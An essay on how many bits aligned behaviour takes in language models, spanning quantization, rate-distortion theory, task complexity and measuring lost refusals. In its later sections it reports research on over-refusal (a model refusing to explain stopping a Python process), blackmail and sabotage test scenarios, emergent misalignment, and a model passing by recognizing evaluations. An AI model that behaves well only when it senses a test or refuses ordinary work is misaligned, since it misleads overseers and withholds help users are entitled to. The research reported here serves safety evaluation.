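# How many bits aligned behaviour takes in a compressed language model

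## Bits, weight updates and lossy compression

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers generally train these models in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, which will continue almost any text it receives, including a recipe for poison. Alignment training then alters the weights so that the resulting model, called the aligned model, follows its developer's intentions by answering questions helpfully and honestly and declining requests for help with serious harm.

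The number of bits aligned behaviour takes is the amount of information that later stage contributes. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Companies and hobbyists routinely compress models before running them, and compression discards information. Someone who compresses an aligned model would like to know whether it will still refuse the requests it refused before. But the question of how many bits aligned behaviour takes can be read in different ways, and the answers can differ by a factor of many thousands. Separating these readings requires some background on weight updates and on lossy compression, which gives up exactness to save space.

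### The update and its rank

Developers usually teach refusal by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to steer training, or by direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The standard quality check, perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text, and it can miss the effects of this training. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) point out in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that a model can keep a low perplexity on harmless text while complying with a harmful request that it used to refuse.

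The update is the difference between the two models' weights. For a single weight matrix,

ΔW = W(aligned) − W(base).

Anyone who already has the base model needs only the updates, ΔW, to rebuild the aligned one. Information theorists call the base model side information because sender and receiver both have it, so it doesn't have to be transmitted. Without compression, the updates are as large as the model, with one number for every weight, so any saving has to come from structure within ΔW.

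One such structure is low rank. A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, and its rank is the number of independent directions it uses to do this. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row, so one column and one row are enough to store the whole matrix. A matrix of rank r with n_in inputs and n_out outputs factors into two thin matrices, B and A, which together hold r(n_in + n_out) numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical dimensions. A square matrix of that width has 16,777,216 entries, while the two factors have 65,536 in total, which is 256 times fewer.

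*LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, made this the basis of a training method. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains only the thin factors, which form an adapter, a small set of weights that can be stored and shipped separately from the model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Across several models, it matched or beat full fine-tuning, which retrains every weight.

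A small adapter that works shows that some small update suffices, but the update a developer actually made may not have been small, since full fine-tuning can change every weight and nothing forces its ΔW to have low rank. The number of parameters in an adapter also doesn't determine its size in bits. The 65,536 numbers above take up about 131 kilobytes at 16 bits each and 8 kilobytes at 1 bit each, and the rank doesn't determine how coarsely they can be rounded. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) argues that rank, parameter count and numerical precision all measure storage, which may not be the information that matters to behaviour. It instead proposes the behavioural rate, the size of the smallest compressed adapter that keeps a stated share of what fine-tuning gained.

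### Quantization

Quantization means storing numbers at lower precision. A b-bit quantizer rounds each number to the nearest of 2^b levels. For weights between −0.08 and 0.08, a 4-bit quantizer with evenly spaced levels has 16 levels, about 0.0107 apart. A weight of 0.0300 falls between the levels 0.0267 and 0.0373, and the quantizer rounds it to 0.0267. No weight moves by more than half a step, about 0.0053. The file then holds a 4-bit index for each weight, plus a scale that the software uses to convert the indices back to the rounded weights.

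Many weights share one scale, so a single outlier can make rounding coarser for all of them. If one weight in the group equals 0.8, the levels have to cover the range from −0.8 to 0.8. The step becomes ten times larger, and every ordinary weight is rounded to one of only two levels. Designers of codecs (methods of encoding and decoding) guard against such outliers by giving each small group of weights its own scale, which takes some extra bits.

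The basic storage arithmetic is simple. A model with 8 billion weights takes

8,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 16,000,000,000 bytes, or 16 GB, at 16 bits per weight,

and a quarter of that, 4 GB, at 4 bits. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator*, which applies the same formula, puts the 16-bit figure at 14.90 GiB. That is the same amount in units of 2^30 bytes. Real files run larger, because scales, padding and any weights that the codec leaves at higher precision also take space. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize*, a tool in a widely used open-source program for running language models, lists Llama 3.1 8B at 14.96 GiB in 16-bit form and 4.58 GiB in a popular "4-bit" format. That format actually averages 4.89 bits per weight. The smallest format on the list has a 1 in its name and averages 2.00. A nominal bit width is therefore a poor substitute for a measured rate, the number of bits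 the description really uses.

*Radio* (Young, 2025) reports that the best methods compress models of 10 to 100 billion weights to an average of 3 or 4 bits per weight with negligible loss of accuracy. Accuracy here means performance on ordinary language tasks, so the result does not cover refusals.

Engineers also quantize something that is not a weight at all. As a model generates text, each of its attention layers (the parts that let a token draw on earlier tokens) computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Keeping them in memory saves computing them again at each step, and the store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. It grows with every token. Sebastian Raschka works through the size for Qwen3 8B, which has 36 such layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At 2 bytes per number, one token adds

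2 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 36 = 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB.

The cache for a context of 32,768 tokens fills 4.5 GiB, and eight conversations of that length fill 36 GiB, more than twice the space of the weights. Storing each cached number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts this by about three quarters. A result in bits per cached number does not convert into one in bits per weight, because rounding the weights changes a fixed set of numbers once, while rounding the cache leaves the weights unchanged and adds error to the intermediate results of each conversation.

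### What a bit buys

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, deals with the least number of bits that lossy compression needs. In its basic setting a source emits random numbers X, an encoder turns a long run of them into bits, and a decoder reconstructs an approximation X̂. The rate is the number of bits per source number. A distortion measure d(x, x̂) puts a cost on each discrepancy, most commonly the squared error (x − x̂)². The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which some code can hold the average distortion to D. The central theorem, which Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of their standard textbook, state and prove, equates this with an expression in which no code appears:

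R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all p(x̂ | x) with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the average number of bits by which learning X̂ reduces uncertainty about X. The minimum is over all rules, including random ones, for choosing a reconstruction given the source value. R(D) is therefore the least information about the original that a reconstruction within the permitted error can carry.

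For a Gaussian source (a bell curve) with variance σ² and squared-error distortion, the minimum has a closed form. Write h for differential entropy, the measure of uncertainty for continuous quantities. Then

I(X; X̂) = h(X) − h(X | X̂) ≥ h(X) − h(X − X̂) ≥ ½ log2(2πeσ²) − ½ log2(2πeD) = ½ log2(σ²/D).

The first inequality holds because knowing X̂ can only lower one's uncertainty about the error X − X̂. The other holds because a Gaussian has the most entropy of any error with mean square D. Both become equalities if X is the sum of X̂ and an independent Gaussian error of variance D, so the bound is attainable:

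R(D) = ½ log2(σ²/D) for 0 < D ≤ σ².

Above σ² the rate is zero, since a decoder that receives nothing can always guess the mean. Solving for the distortion gives

D(R) = σ² · 2^(−2R).

Each extra bit multiplies the right-hand side by 2^(−2), which cuts the squared error to a quarter and halves the typical size of an error. Girod gives this as a rule of thumb of about 6 decibels per bit in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a set of lecture slides on image and video compression.

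| Bits per weight | 8 billion weights | Smallest squared error, Gaussian source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 GB | σ² / 65,536 |
| 4 | 4 GB | σ² / 256 |
| 3 | 3 GB | σ² / 64 |
| 2 | 2 GB | σ² / 16 |
| 1 | 1 GB | σ² / 4 |

Simple quantizers fall short of these limits. With 1 bit per number, the natural scheme records only the sign and reconstructs every value as plus or minus 0.80σ. Its squared error is 0.363σ², against a limit of 0.25σ². To approach the limit, an encoder has to treat long blocks of numbers jointly. This helps even when the numbers are independent, which Cover and Thomas call somewhat surprising. Practical codecs also waste bits by giving every level an index of the same length, although some levels occur far more often than others. *HyperQuant* (2026), which treats compressing both weights and cache as a rate-distortion problem, recovers part of that waste with variable-length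 codes.

Weights are not exactly Gaussian, but Girod notes that any other source with the same variance needs fewer bits for the same squared error, so the formula overestimates the bits needed. Young models the output error from quantizing a group of weights to B bits as proportional to 2^(−2B), so each extra bit again cuts the error by a factor of four. This approximation holds when B is high enough, and Young uses it to decide which groups get more bits.

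A harder issue is whether squared error is the right measure. Cover and Thomas give the example of a speech recording shifted very slightly in time, which has a large squared error but sounds the same to a listener. A model can also perform worse despite a lower error. David and colleagues compressed an adapter for mathematics to about 1 bit per number in two ways, one of them tuned to minimize error in the weights. The tuned version had a lower relative error, 0.54 against 0.56, but kept 3% of what fine-tuning had gained, while the plain version kept 86%. The tuned version had saved bits by deleting rows that contributed little to the squared error but a lot to the behaviour.

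The definition of R(D) also uses average distortion. A safety evaluator may care more about the worst prompt than the typical one, and the theorem does not directly apply to a distortion measure that takes the maximum over individual errors.

### Description length and why a found description is only an upper bound

Algorithmic information theory deals with how many bits it takes to describe one particular object, such as a trained model, whereas Shannon's theory concerns a source that emits numbers at random. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity near a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter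 than itself. Changing the programming language shifts the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other.

Most of the digits in a model's weights may not matter, so exact reproduction is too strict a requirement. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) instead defines task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score on a task, with or without access to a given model. In one example, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raises Olmo3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. The pretrained models in the study had scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. This length excludes the model and the standard Python libraries, both of which the program can use.

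That figure is an upper bound on the length of the shortest such program, and anyone can check it by running the 4,358-bit program. Proving that no shorter program exists would require ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for determining which. This is Turing's halting problem, and it is why neither Kolmogorov complexity nor task complexity is computable. Searches for short descriptions can therefore only lower the estimate. Finding a short program shows that the behaviour takes few bits to specify, but if a long search fails, the behaviour may need many bits or the searchers may have missed a shorter program.

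The same applies to compressed adapters. David and colleagues state that their rates are what a particular codec achieves on a particular trained adapter, so they are neither a Shannon rate-distortion function nor an optimum. The rates also depend on the base model, which acts as the receiver. The same training data can need substantially different numbers of bits on different base models, and the ranking of datasets can change too.

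### Three questions under one title

With these terms in hand, the question of how many bits aligned behaviour takes separates into three.

- How many bits does it take to specify the behaviour to someone who already has the base model? The answer is a total, in bits or bytes, and the base model stays at full precision.
- At how many bits per weight does a compressed aligned model still behave as it should? This calls for a collapse threshold: the bit width below which the loss of refusals exceeds a stated limit, for a given model and codec.
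- How many extra bits does it cost to protect the behaviour in a model that would otherwise lose it? The answer is a surcharge on the size of the compressed model.

Direct evidence on how many bits it takes to specify a behaviour comes mostly from tasks other than safety. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured mathematics, translation and instruction following, and they write that models are "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. Refusing harmful requests plausibly takes about as few bits to specify, but this is an inference. Even if a few kilobytes were enough, it would not follow that refusals survive heavy compression.

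An update of a few kilobytes works only with an intact base model. It can be that small because it relies on the model's existing ability to understand a request, recognize that it is dangerous and word a reply. Compressing the aligned model makes the base weights less precise along with the update, so whether refusals survive also depends on weights that the update doesn't encode.

The number of bits needed to write down an update does little to determine whether the update survives quantization. Suppose that alignment training moved each weight by 0.001 and that the weights were then rounded by the 4-bit quantizer with steps of 0.0107. The rounding error on a single weight is typically around 0.003, three times the change, so the update seems lost when each weight is considered separately. But a layer adds up thousands of products. If it sums over 4,096 weights with inputs of plus or minus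 1, and the rounding errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel and leave a total error of about 0.2. For an input whose signs match those of the update, the update contributes 4,096 × 0.001, or about 4.1, which is far larger than the error. For an unrelated input, it contributes only about 0.06, which is smaller than the error. The outcome depends on how the update lines up with the inputs that matter and with the rounding errors.

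A compact behaviour may also be fragile. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantization, parameter noise and hardware faults among the generic disturbances that may weaken safety behaviour without any attacker. Xu and colleagues offer a geometric reason, which is that refusal depends on a few directions in the model's internal activity while perplexity averages over all of them, so noise can damage those few directions and barely change perplexity. When they quantized the KV cache of eleven models and kept the weights at 16 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B began to lose its refusals at 6 bits per cached number, while Gemma-2-9B kept them down to 3. The two models are similar in size and training, and the number of bits needed to specify a refusal would not predict so wide a gap.

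The extra memory needed to protect aligned behaviour depends on where compression does the damage and how selectively a codec can avoid it. In an 8-billion-weight model with 32 equal layers at 4 bits per weight, for example, keeping a single critical layer at 16 bits would raise the average to 4.375 bits per weight and the file size from 4 GB to 4.375 GB. That increase is modest for deployment, and Xu and colleagues report memory overheads of typically 0 to 7% for their own repairs to the cache. But the extra 3 billion bits are nearly 700,000 times the length of the program that taught Olmo3 32B to do school mathematics.

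## Choosing the behaviour, the tolerance and the reference model

The number of bits needed to specify aligned behaviour depends on what counts as behaving well, how much error is acceptable and what the receiver already has. Write θ for the weights of the base model and ε for the largest acceptable error. The behavioural description length is then

L(ε | θ) = min { len(c) : Err(Dec(c, θ)) ≤ ε }.

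Here the code c is a string of bits, Dec is a fixed decoder that combines c with the base model to produce a working model, and Err is that model's error on a stated range of prompts. L is the length of the shortest code that keeps the error within ε with this base model. The code could be a compressed adapter, a prompt or a set of training examples, as long as the decoder can turn it into a model.

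Task complexity, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it, has the same form, but with a minimum score instead of a maximum error. Their formal definition of a task includes a probability distribution over inputs and a scoring function, so changing the mix of prompts or the marking scheme changes the task. They found no principled way to choose one length and one score at which adaptation counts as superficial, so they plotted the whole trade-off between the two. The length also depends on the decoder. Theirs already includes the software for running language models. Otherwise the code would have to contain that software, which is far larger than their 545-byte program for school mathematics.

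The choice of behaviour can change the number of bits from very few to very many. Suppose the only requirement is to refuse harmful requests. A program that replies "I cannot help with that." to everything makes no errors. The sentence has 24 characters, or 192 bits at 8 bits each, and the program needs no language model. If harmless requests must also get good answers, the code has to use a capable model and specify when to refuse.

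The reference model matters as much. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared versions of SmolLM3 3B and Olmo3 7B from successive stages of training. Programs that started from the pretrained versions could reach strong scores on mathematics, translation and instruction following, but they typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach the plateau. Programs that started from versions that had been through the developers' later training did as well and were several orders of magnitude shorter. In the extreme case for refusal, where the reference is the aligned model itself and the target is its own behaviour, L is zero by definition.

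The same code can produce different behaviour on different reference models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave. They then gave the models ordinary alignment training, whose data can be treated as the code. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which Spec the earlier documents discussed.

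### Labelling 1,000 prompts

A small example shows how many bits the tolerance and the side information can save. A sender knows which of 1,000 prompts are harmful. The receiver has the prompts but not the labels, and each prompt is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Sending every label exactly takes 1,000 bits.

Now allow 5% error, or 50 wrong labels. The obvious economy is to send 900 labels and let the receiver guess the other 100, about half of them wrongly. This takes 900 bits, but a better code exists. Its length depends on the binary entropy,

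h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p),

which is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. There are 2^1000 possible lists of labels. At most about 2^286 of them lie within 50 changes of any given list, where 286 is 1,000 × h(0.05). One reconstructed list can therefore serve at most 2^286 true ones, and covering all of them takes at least 2^714 reconstructions. Naming one of those takes

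1,000 × (1 − h(0.05)) ≈ 714 bits,

or about 89 bytes. Codes for long lists can come arbitrarily close to this rate per label, while a code for only 1,000 prompts needs slightly more.

| Permitted error | Bits for 1,000 labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 919 |
| 5% | 714 |
| 10% | 531 |
| 50% | 0 |

The calculation so far assumes that the receiver has no information about which prompts are harmful. Suppose instead that the sender and receiver share a model that already labels 92% of the prompts correctly. The sender then only has to correct some of the model's mistakes, which takes h(0.08) − h(0.05), about 0.116 bits per prompt, or 116 bits in total. If the model already labels 95% correctly, the sender doesn't need to send any bits for the labels.

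The model still has to act on the distinction. A base model may be able to tell a recipe for poison from a recipe for soup and still continue both. The instruction "Refuse requests for help with serious harm; answer all others." has 62 characters, or 496 bits before compression. A list of labels for a few hundred prompts is shorter, but it grows with every new prompt, and beyond about 700 prompts it is longer than the instruction. Testing would show whether a particular base model follows the instruction closely enough to stay within 5% error.

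### The switch and the knowledge needed to set it

In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) built a model in which one explicit bit selects between refusing and answering. They started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, and inserted a module halfway through its layers. The module reads the prompt and outputs a safety bit, along with some further bits that turned out to affect mainly style and wording. The upper layers then generate the reply with the safety bit as an input.

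In the first stage of training, the researchers froze the original model and trained the new module to classify 36,000 prompts, half safe and half unsafe. In the second, they paired each of 9,000 ordinary prompts with both a helpful answer and a stock refusal. Because the prompt was the same for both replies, only the safety bit indicated which one the model should produce.

The switch worked on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that tests whether a model refuses safe requests or answers unsafe ones. The model refused every prompt when the bit was 0. When the bit was 1, it behaved much like the original model, helping with 95.2% of the safe prompts and refusing 39.0% of the unsafe ones, compared with the original's 94.8% and 42.0%.

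Setting the switch correctly was much harder. When the module set the bit, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but helped with only about a third of the safe ones. For example, it refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Yet the module had separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly on held-out prompts from its training collections. The safe prompts there came from a set of general instructions and the unsafe ones from a safety dataset, so the module may have learned to tell the two sources apart by topic or wording. Feng and colleagues blame the narrow range of the training data.

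Safe behaviour takes more than one bit, because the bit covers only one prompt. An outsider who set it for each of the 1,000 prompts above would have to send 1,000 bits, or 714 with 5% error. If the model sets the bit itself, the description length should include the classifier. In both cases it should also include the trained parts that make the upper layers respond to the bit. The experiment is also weak evidence about what a base model already knows, because the classifier read the layers of a chat model, whose earlier alignment training may have helped to separate the two classes.

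### Measures of error

On XSTest, Feng and colleagues' model handled unsafe prompts far better than the original Llama but made more errors overall. The original mishandled 129 of the 450 prompts, failing to refuse 116 unsafe ones and failing to help with 13 safe ones. The new model, setting its own bit, mishandled 1 unsafe prompt and 168 safe ones. A tolerance for aligned behaviour therefore needs to limit both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones (over-refusal).

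Compression can produce the same ambiguity. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. An evaluator who counted only lost refusals would have concluded that compression made the model safer.

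Choosing the behaviour also means deciding what counts as compliance. In another of Kaya's tests, the model was given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and had to continue for up to 128 tokens. A language model judge rated 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Many of the replies opened like a refusal, began to comply and then hit the length limit. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to deliver, whereas the judge tended to do so only when the harmful content itself appeared. With ε at 30%, the replies pass under the judge's labels but not under Kaya's.

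Some measures need no judge. Squared error in the weights is the easiest to compute, but it can be lower for an adapter that works worse, as David and colleagues found for mathematics. Perplexity on ordinary text can hide a loss of refusals, the problem that gives *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) its title. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is closer to what an evaluator wants, because it compares the two models' predictions directly:

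KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log2( p(x) / q(x) ),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to the next token x. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the original's tokens with a code designed for the compressed model, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Compression can change a model's decision even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, one refusing and one complying, and the model always picks the more likely one. If compression lowers the probability of refusing from 0.51 to 0.49, the divergence is only about 0.001 bits, but the model now complies. If compression lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the divergence is 0.26 bits, more than 200 times larger, but the model still refuses. Averaging the divergence over many tokens of harmless text would make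 the lost refusal even harder to detect.

### Flips, shift and churn

The alternative is to give both models the same prompts and compare their decisions one by one. A flip is a prompt on which the compressed model's decision differs from the original's. Churn is the share of prompts that flip, and shift is the net change in a rate, such as the refusal rate. The invented counts below are for two compressed copies of a model that refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts.

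| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Original and copy both refuse | 860 | 898 |
| Original refuses, copy complies | 40 | 2 |
| Original complies, copy refuses | 38 | 0 |
| Original and copy both comply | 62 | 100 |
| Copy's refusal rate | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Shift | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |
| Churn | 7.8% | 0.2% |

The refusal rates cannot distinguish the copies, although A has 78 flips and B has 2. Flips can nearly cancel in real models too. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized reward models, which score answers and so help to train other models or select their output. In one case, a 4-bit version got 60 comparisons wrong that the original got right, and 59 right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, from 88.41% to 88.38%, although 3.99% of its 2,985 decisions had changed. Those decisions were preferences between two answers,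 so the figures don't carry over to refusals, but flips in opposite directions cancel in a refusal rate in the same way.

Preserving individual decisions takes more information than preserving a rate. A rule that refuses at random nine times in ten matches the original's refusal rate on average, and the number 0.9 takes only a few bits to send. But the rule would disagree with the original on 18% of the prompts. For a receiver with no side information, matching the original on 99% of them takes h(0.1) − h(0.01) bits per prompt, or about 388 bits for the thousand. Some of those bits reproduce the original's mistakes. A rule that refuses all 1,000 prompts would correct those mistakes without these bits, so an evaluator has to choose whether to target the original model's behaviour or the right answer.

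A limit on churn can also be too strict. Kaya made 8-bit copies of three chat models, which predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals. With the compliant opening in place, the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the rate of harmful replies shifted by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none of them distinguishable from zero. For two of the models, Kaya regenerated 100 replies from unchanged weights and got identical text, so random variation in the software did not cause the label changes in those two. Kaya's explanation is that many replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where a different early token can switch the rest of the reply from one to the other.

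A 5% limit on churn would reject two of those three copies without any evidence that they were less safe. Kaya therefore treats churn as context and compares the shift in a 4-bit copy with the shift in an 8-bit one. Shewale and colleagues agree that churn isn't damage in itself, but they give it more weight, arguing that high churn means the deployed model is no longer the one that passed the benchmark. Both positions seem reasonable, and they lead to different values of L.

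### What a refusal test leaves out

Refusal is convenient to measure because the decision is nearly binary and many prompt sets exist. But alignment training is also supposed to make a model honest and helpful, and some of the failures that worry developers involve no harmful request. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, describes emergent misalignment, in which training an aligned model on one undesirable behaviour leads to unrelated kinds of misconduct. Counting refusals on a fixed set of prompts could easily miss such misconduct.

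The definition of L worsens this problem, because a search for the shortest code will exploit any quirk of the test. For a test of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, a plain list of the answers takes at most 1,000 bits, provided the decoder can recognize each prompt. The test therefore can't show that the behaviour needs more than 1,000 bits plus the fixed number needed for the lookup, even though the list gives no answer for any other prompt. Fresh prompts of the same kind would expose a memorized list, but not a rule that works only for that kind of prompt.

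Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran into this problem with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant avoided misconduct, but this reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also gave ethical reasons for its choice reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set, of about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

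That was close to success on the test itself, but training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues regard this as a risk, since such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A dataset in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice worked better. Just 3 million tokens of it produced the same improvement on the original test, and the resulting model had the best overall misalignment score on an older version of the audit.

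So a short description can have broad effects. The advice dataset was 28 times smaller than the large set of dilemmas, but its effects reached further. Its quality mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, misconduct on the test was 19%. Token counts are only a loose guide to description length, since nobody searched for the smallest dataset that would work.

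A model can also pass by recognizing the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% misaligned on Anthropic's existing tests before release, partly because it had become much better at recognizing evaluations. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that awareness from its internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. If Err is measured only on recognizable tests, the code "behave well when this looks like a test" is enough to keep it low.

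Such narrow effects seem to be common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that work on Claude's character has frequently changed its behaviour in only a limited range of contexts. In an essay quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment.

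*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers contrary evidence. AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents aimed directly at safety benchmarks, yet their best methods also improved results on a held-out benchmark and in multi-turn audits. One plausible reason is that each agent had to do well on several benchmarks while largely preserving general ability, which made a trick that suited only one benchmark less useful. An evaluator can build the same requirement into L by setting separate limits on several kinds of error and keeping at least one kind out of the search for a short code.

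## Bounding the cost with prompts, training data and feedback

Any code that produces the behaviour gives an upper bound on the behavioural description length L. One reason to expect a low bound is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after turning a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower with only 1,000 training examples. Chen, Perin and colleagues cite further evidence in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025). Alignment often changes mainly stylistic tokens, and a few restyled examples in the prompt can improve a model's alignment without any training.

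The hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "format" undefined, so people could accept the same experiments and still disagree about it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore restate it in terms of task complexity. For a task T, a target score δ, a program P and model weights θ, they define

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ },

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ },

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

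The first two are the task's complexity without and with the model, and their difference, I, is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one.

The quantity I cannot be negative, because a program can always ignore the model. It also cannot exceed the length of the model's shortest description by more than a constant, because a program without access to the model could include that description. Nobody has measured I for a realistic task. For school mathematics, for example, this would require finding the shortest program that solves the problems without a pretrained model.

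Task complexity is uncomputable, like Kolmogorov complexity, which it includes as a special case. If a task has no input and its only correct answer is the string s, the shortest program that solves it is the shortest program that prints s.

The choice of machine changes the program's length by at most a constant, which is negligible for a program of a gigabyte but not for one of a few hundred bytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose a Python interpreter with all its libraries. On that machine, the script that loads a compressed prompt and runs the model takes 3,704 bits, before counting the prompt. Most of the shortest programs consisted of such a script and a prompt. If their 4,358-bit program for mathematics did too, the script accounts for 85% of its length, leaving only 654 bits for the prompt.

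### Programs made from prompts, data and adapters

The experiments used three kinds of program, all of which give valid upper bounds.

A prompt program stores a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and places before every question. The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses the language model's predictions. A token that the model assigns probability p takes −log2 p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes very few bits to store.

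A data program stores compressed training examples. It decodes a batch, trains the model on it, decodes the next batch with the updated model, and continues until the data run out. An adapter program instead stores the adapter's trained weights, usually at 16 bits each. Bayesian-LoRA, an adapter method that learns a rank and a precision for each matrix, needs fewer bits.

Only the length of the final program counts, so the search for it can use any amount of computation and data.

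Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, mostly using checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics), English-to-French translation from the FLORES collection, and IFEval, which checks whether a model's output follows simple rules such as using only lowercase. The data programs contained between 8 and 32,768 examples. The researchers kept each program that no other program matched or beat on both length and score.

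| Model | Task | Program length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% correct |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits | 78.4% correct |
| Olmo3 7B | FLORES | 3,992 bits | BLEU score rises from 22.63 to 34.43 |
| All three | IFEval | slightly above 10 million bits | highest score reached |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference. On these curves, most of the shortest programs came from prompts, the middle ones from training data and the longest from adapters. Longer programs brought steeply diminishing returns. On GSM8K, the last 6.2 points in the table took about 275 times as many bits as the program that reached 72.2%.

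### What post-training does to the bound

Post-training, the developers' training after pretraining, includes alignment training and makes the programs for Olmo3 7B much shorter. With a randomly initialized model, no program scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained model could reach 67.6%. The pretrained model needed 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain.

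Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Part of the effect may come from familiarity with the tests, since the developers of both models had included training data for both benchmarks.

The bits have moved from the program into the model. Let θ be the base model, θ′ the post-trained one, and K(θ′ | θ) the length of the shortest program that turns θ into θ′. Someone who has only θ can rebuild θ′ and then run the short program, so

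C(T_δ | θ) ≤ K(θ′ | θ) + C(T_δ | θ′) + constant.

The shortest description of the update must therefore be at least as long as the drop in task complexity, up to a constant. In practice, this lower bound can't show that an update contains many bits, because the experiments give only an upper bound on C(T_δ | θ).

That bound can be very loose. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. But the mathematics training set compresses to about 30 million bits. If the training software is deterministic, a program that contains the data and repeats the training run would produce the same weights and be more than 1,600 times shorter.

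### Objections to the hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, studied how performance on standard benchmarks changes with the number of fine-tuning examples. A few examples generally did not bring a pretrained model close to its best score, though they should have if the model already had the knowledge. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, calls the hypothesis wrong because post-training now raises scores on a range of reasoning tests, and because what looks like style, such as writing out a long chain of thought, works on top of behaviour.

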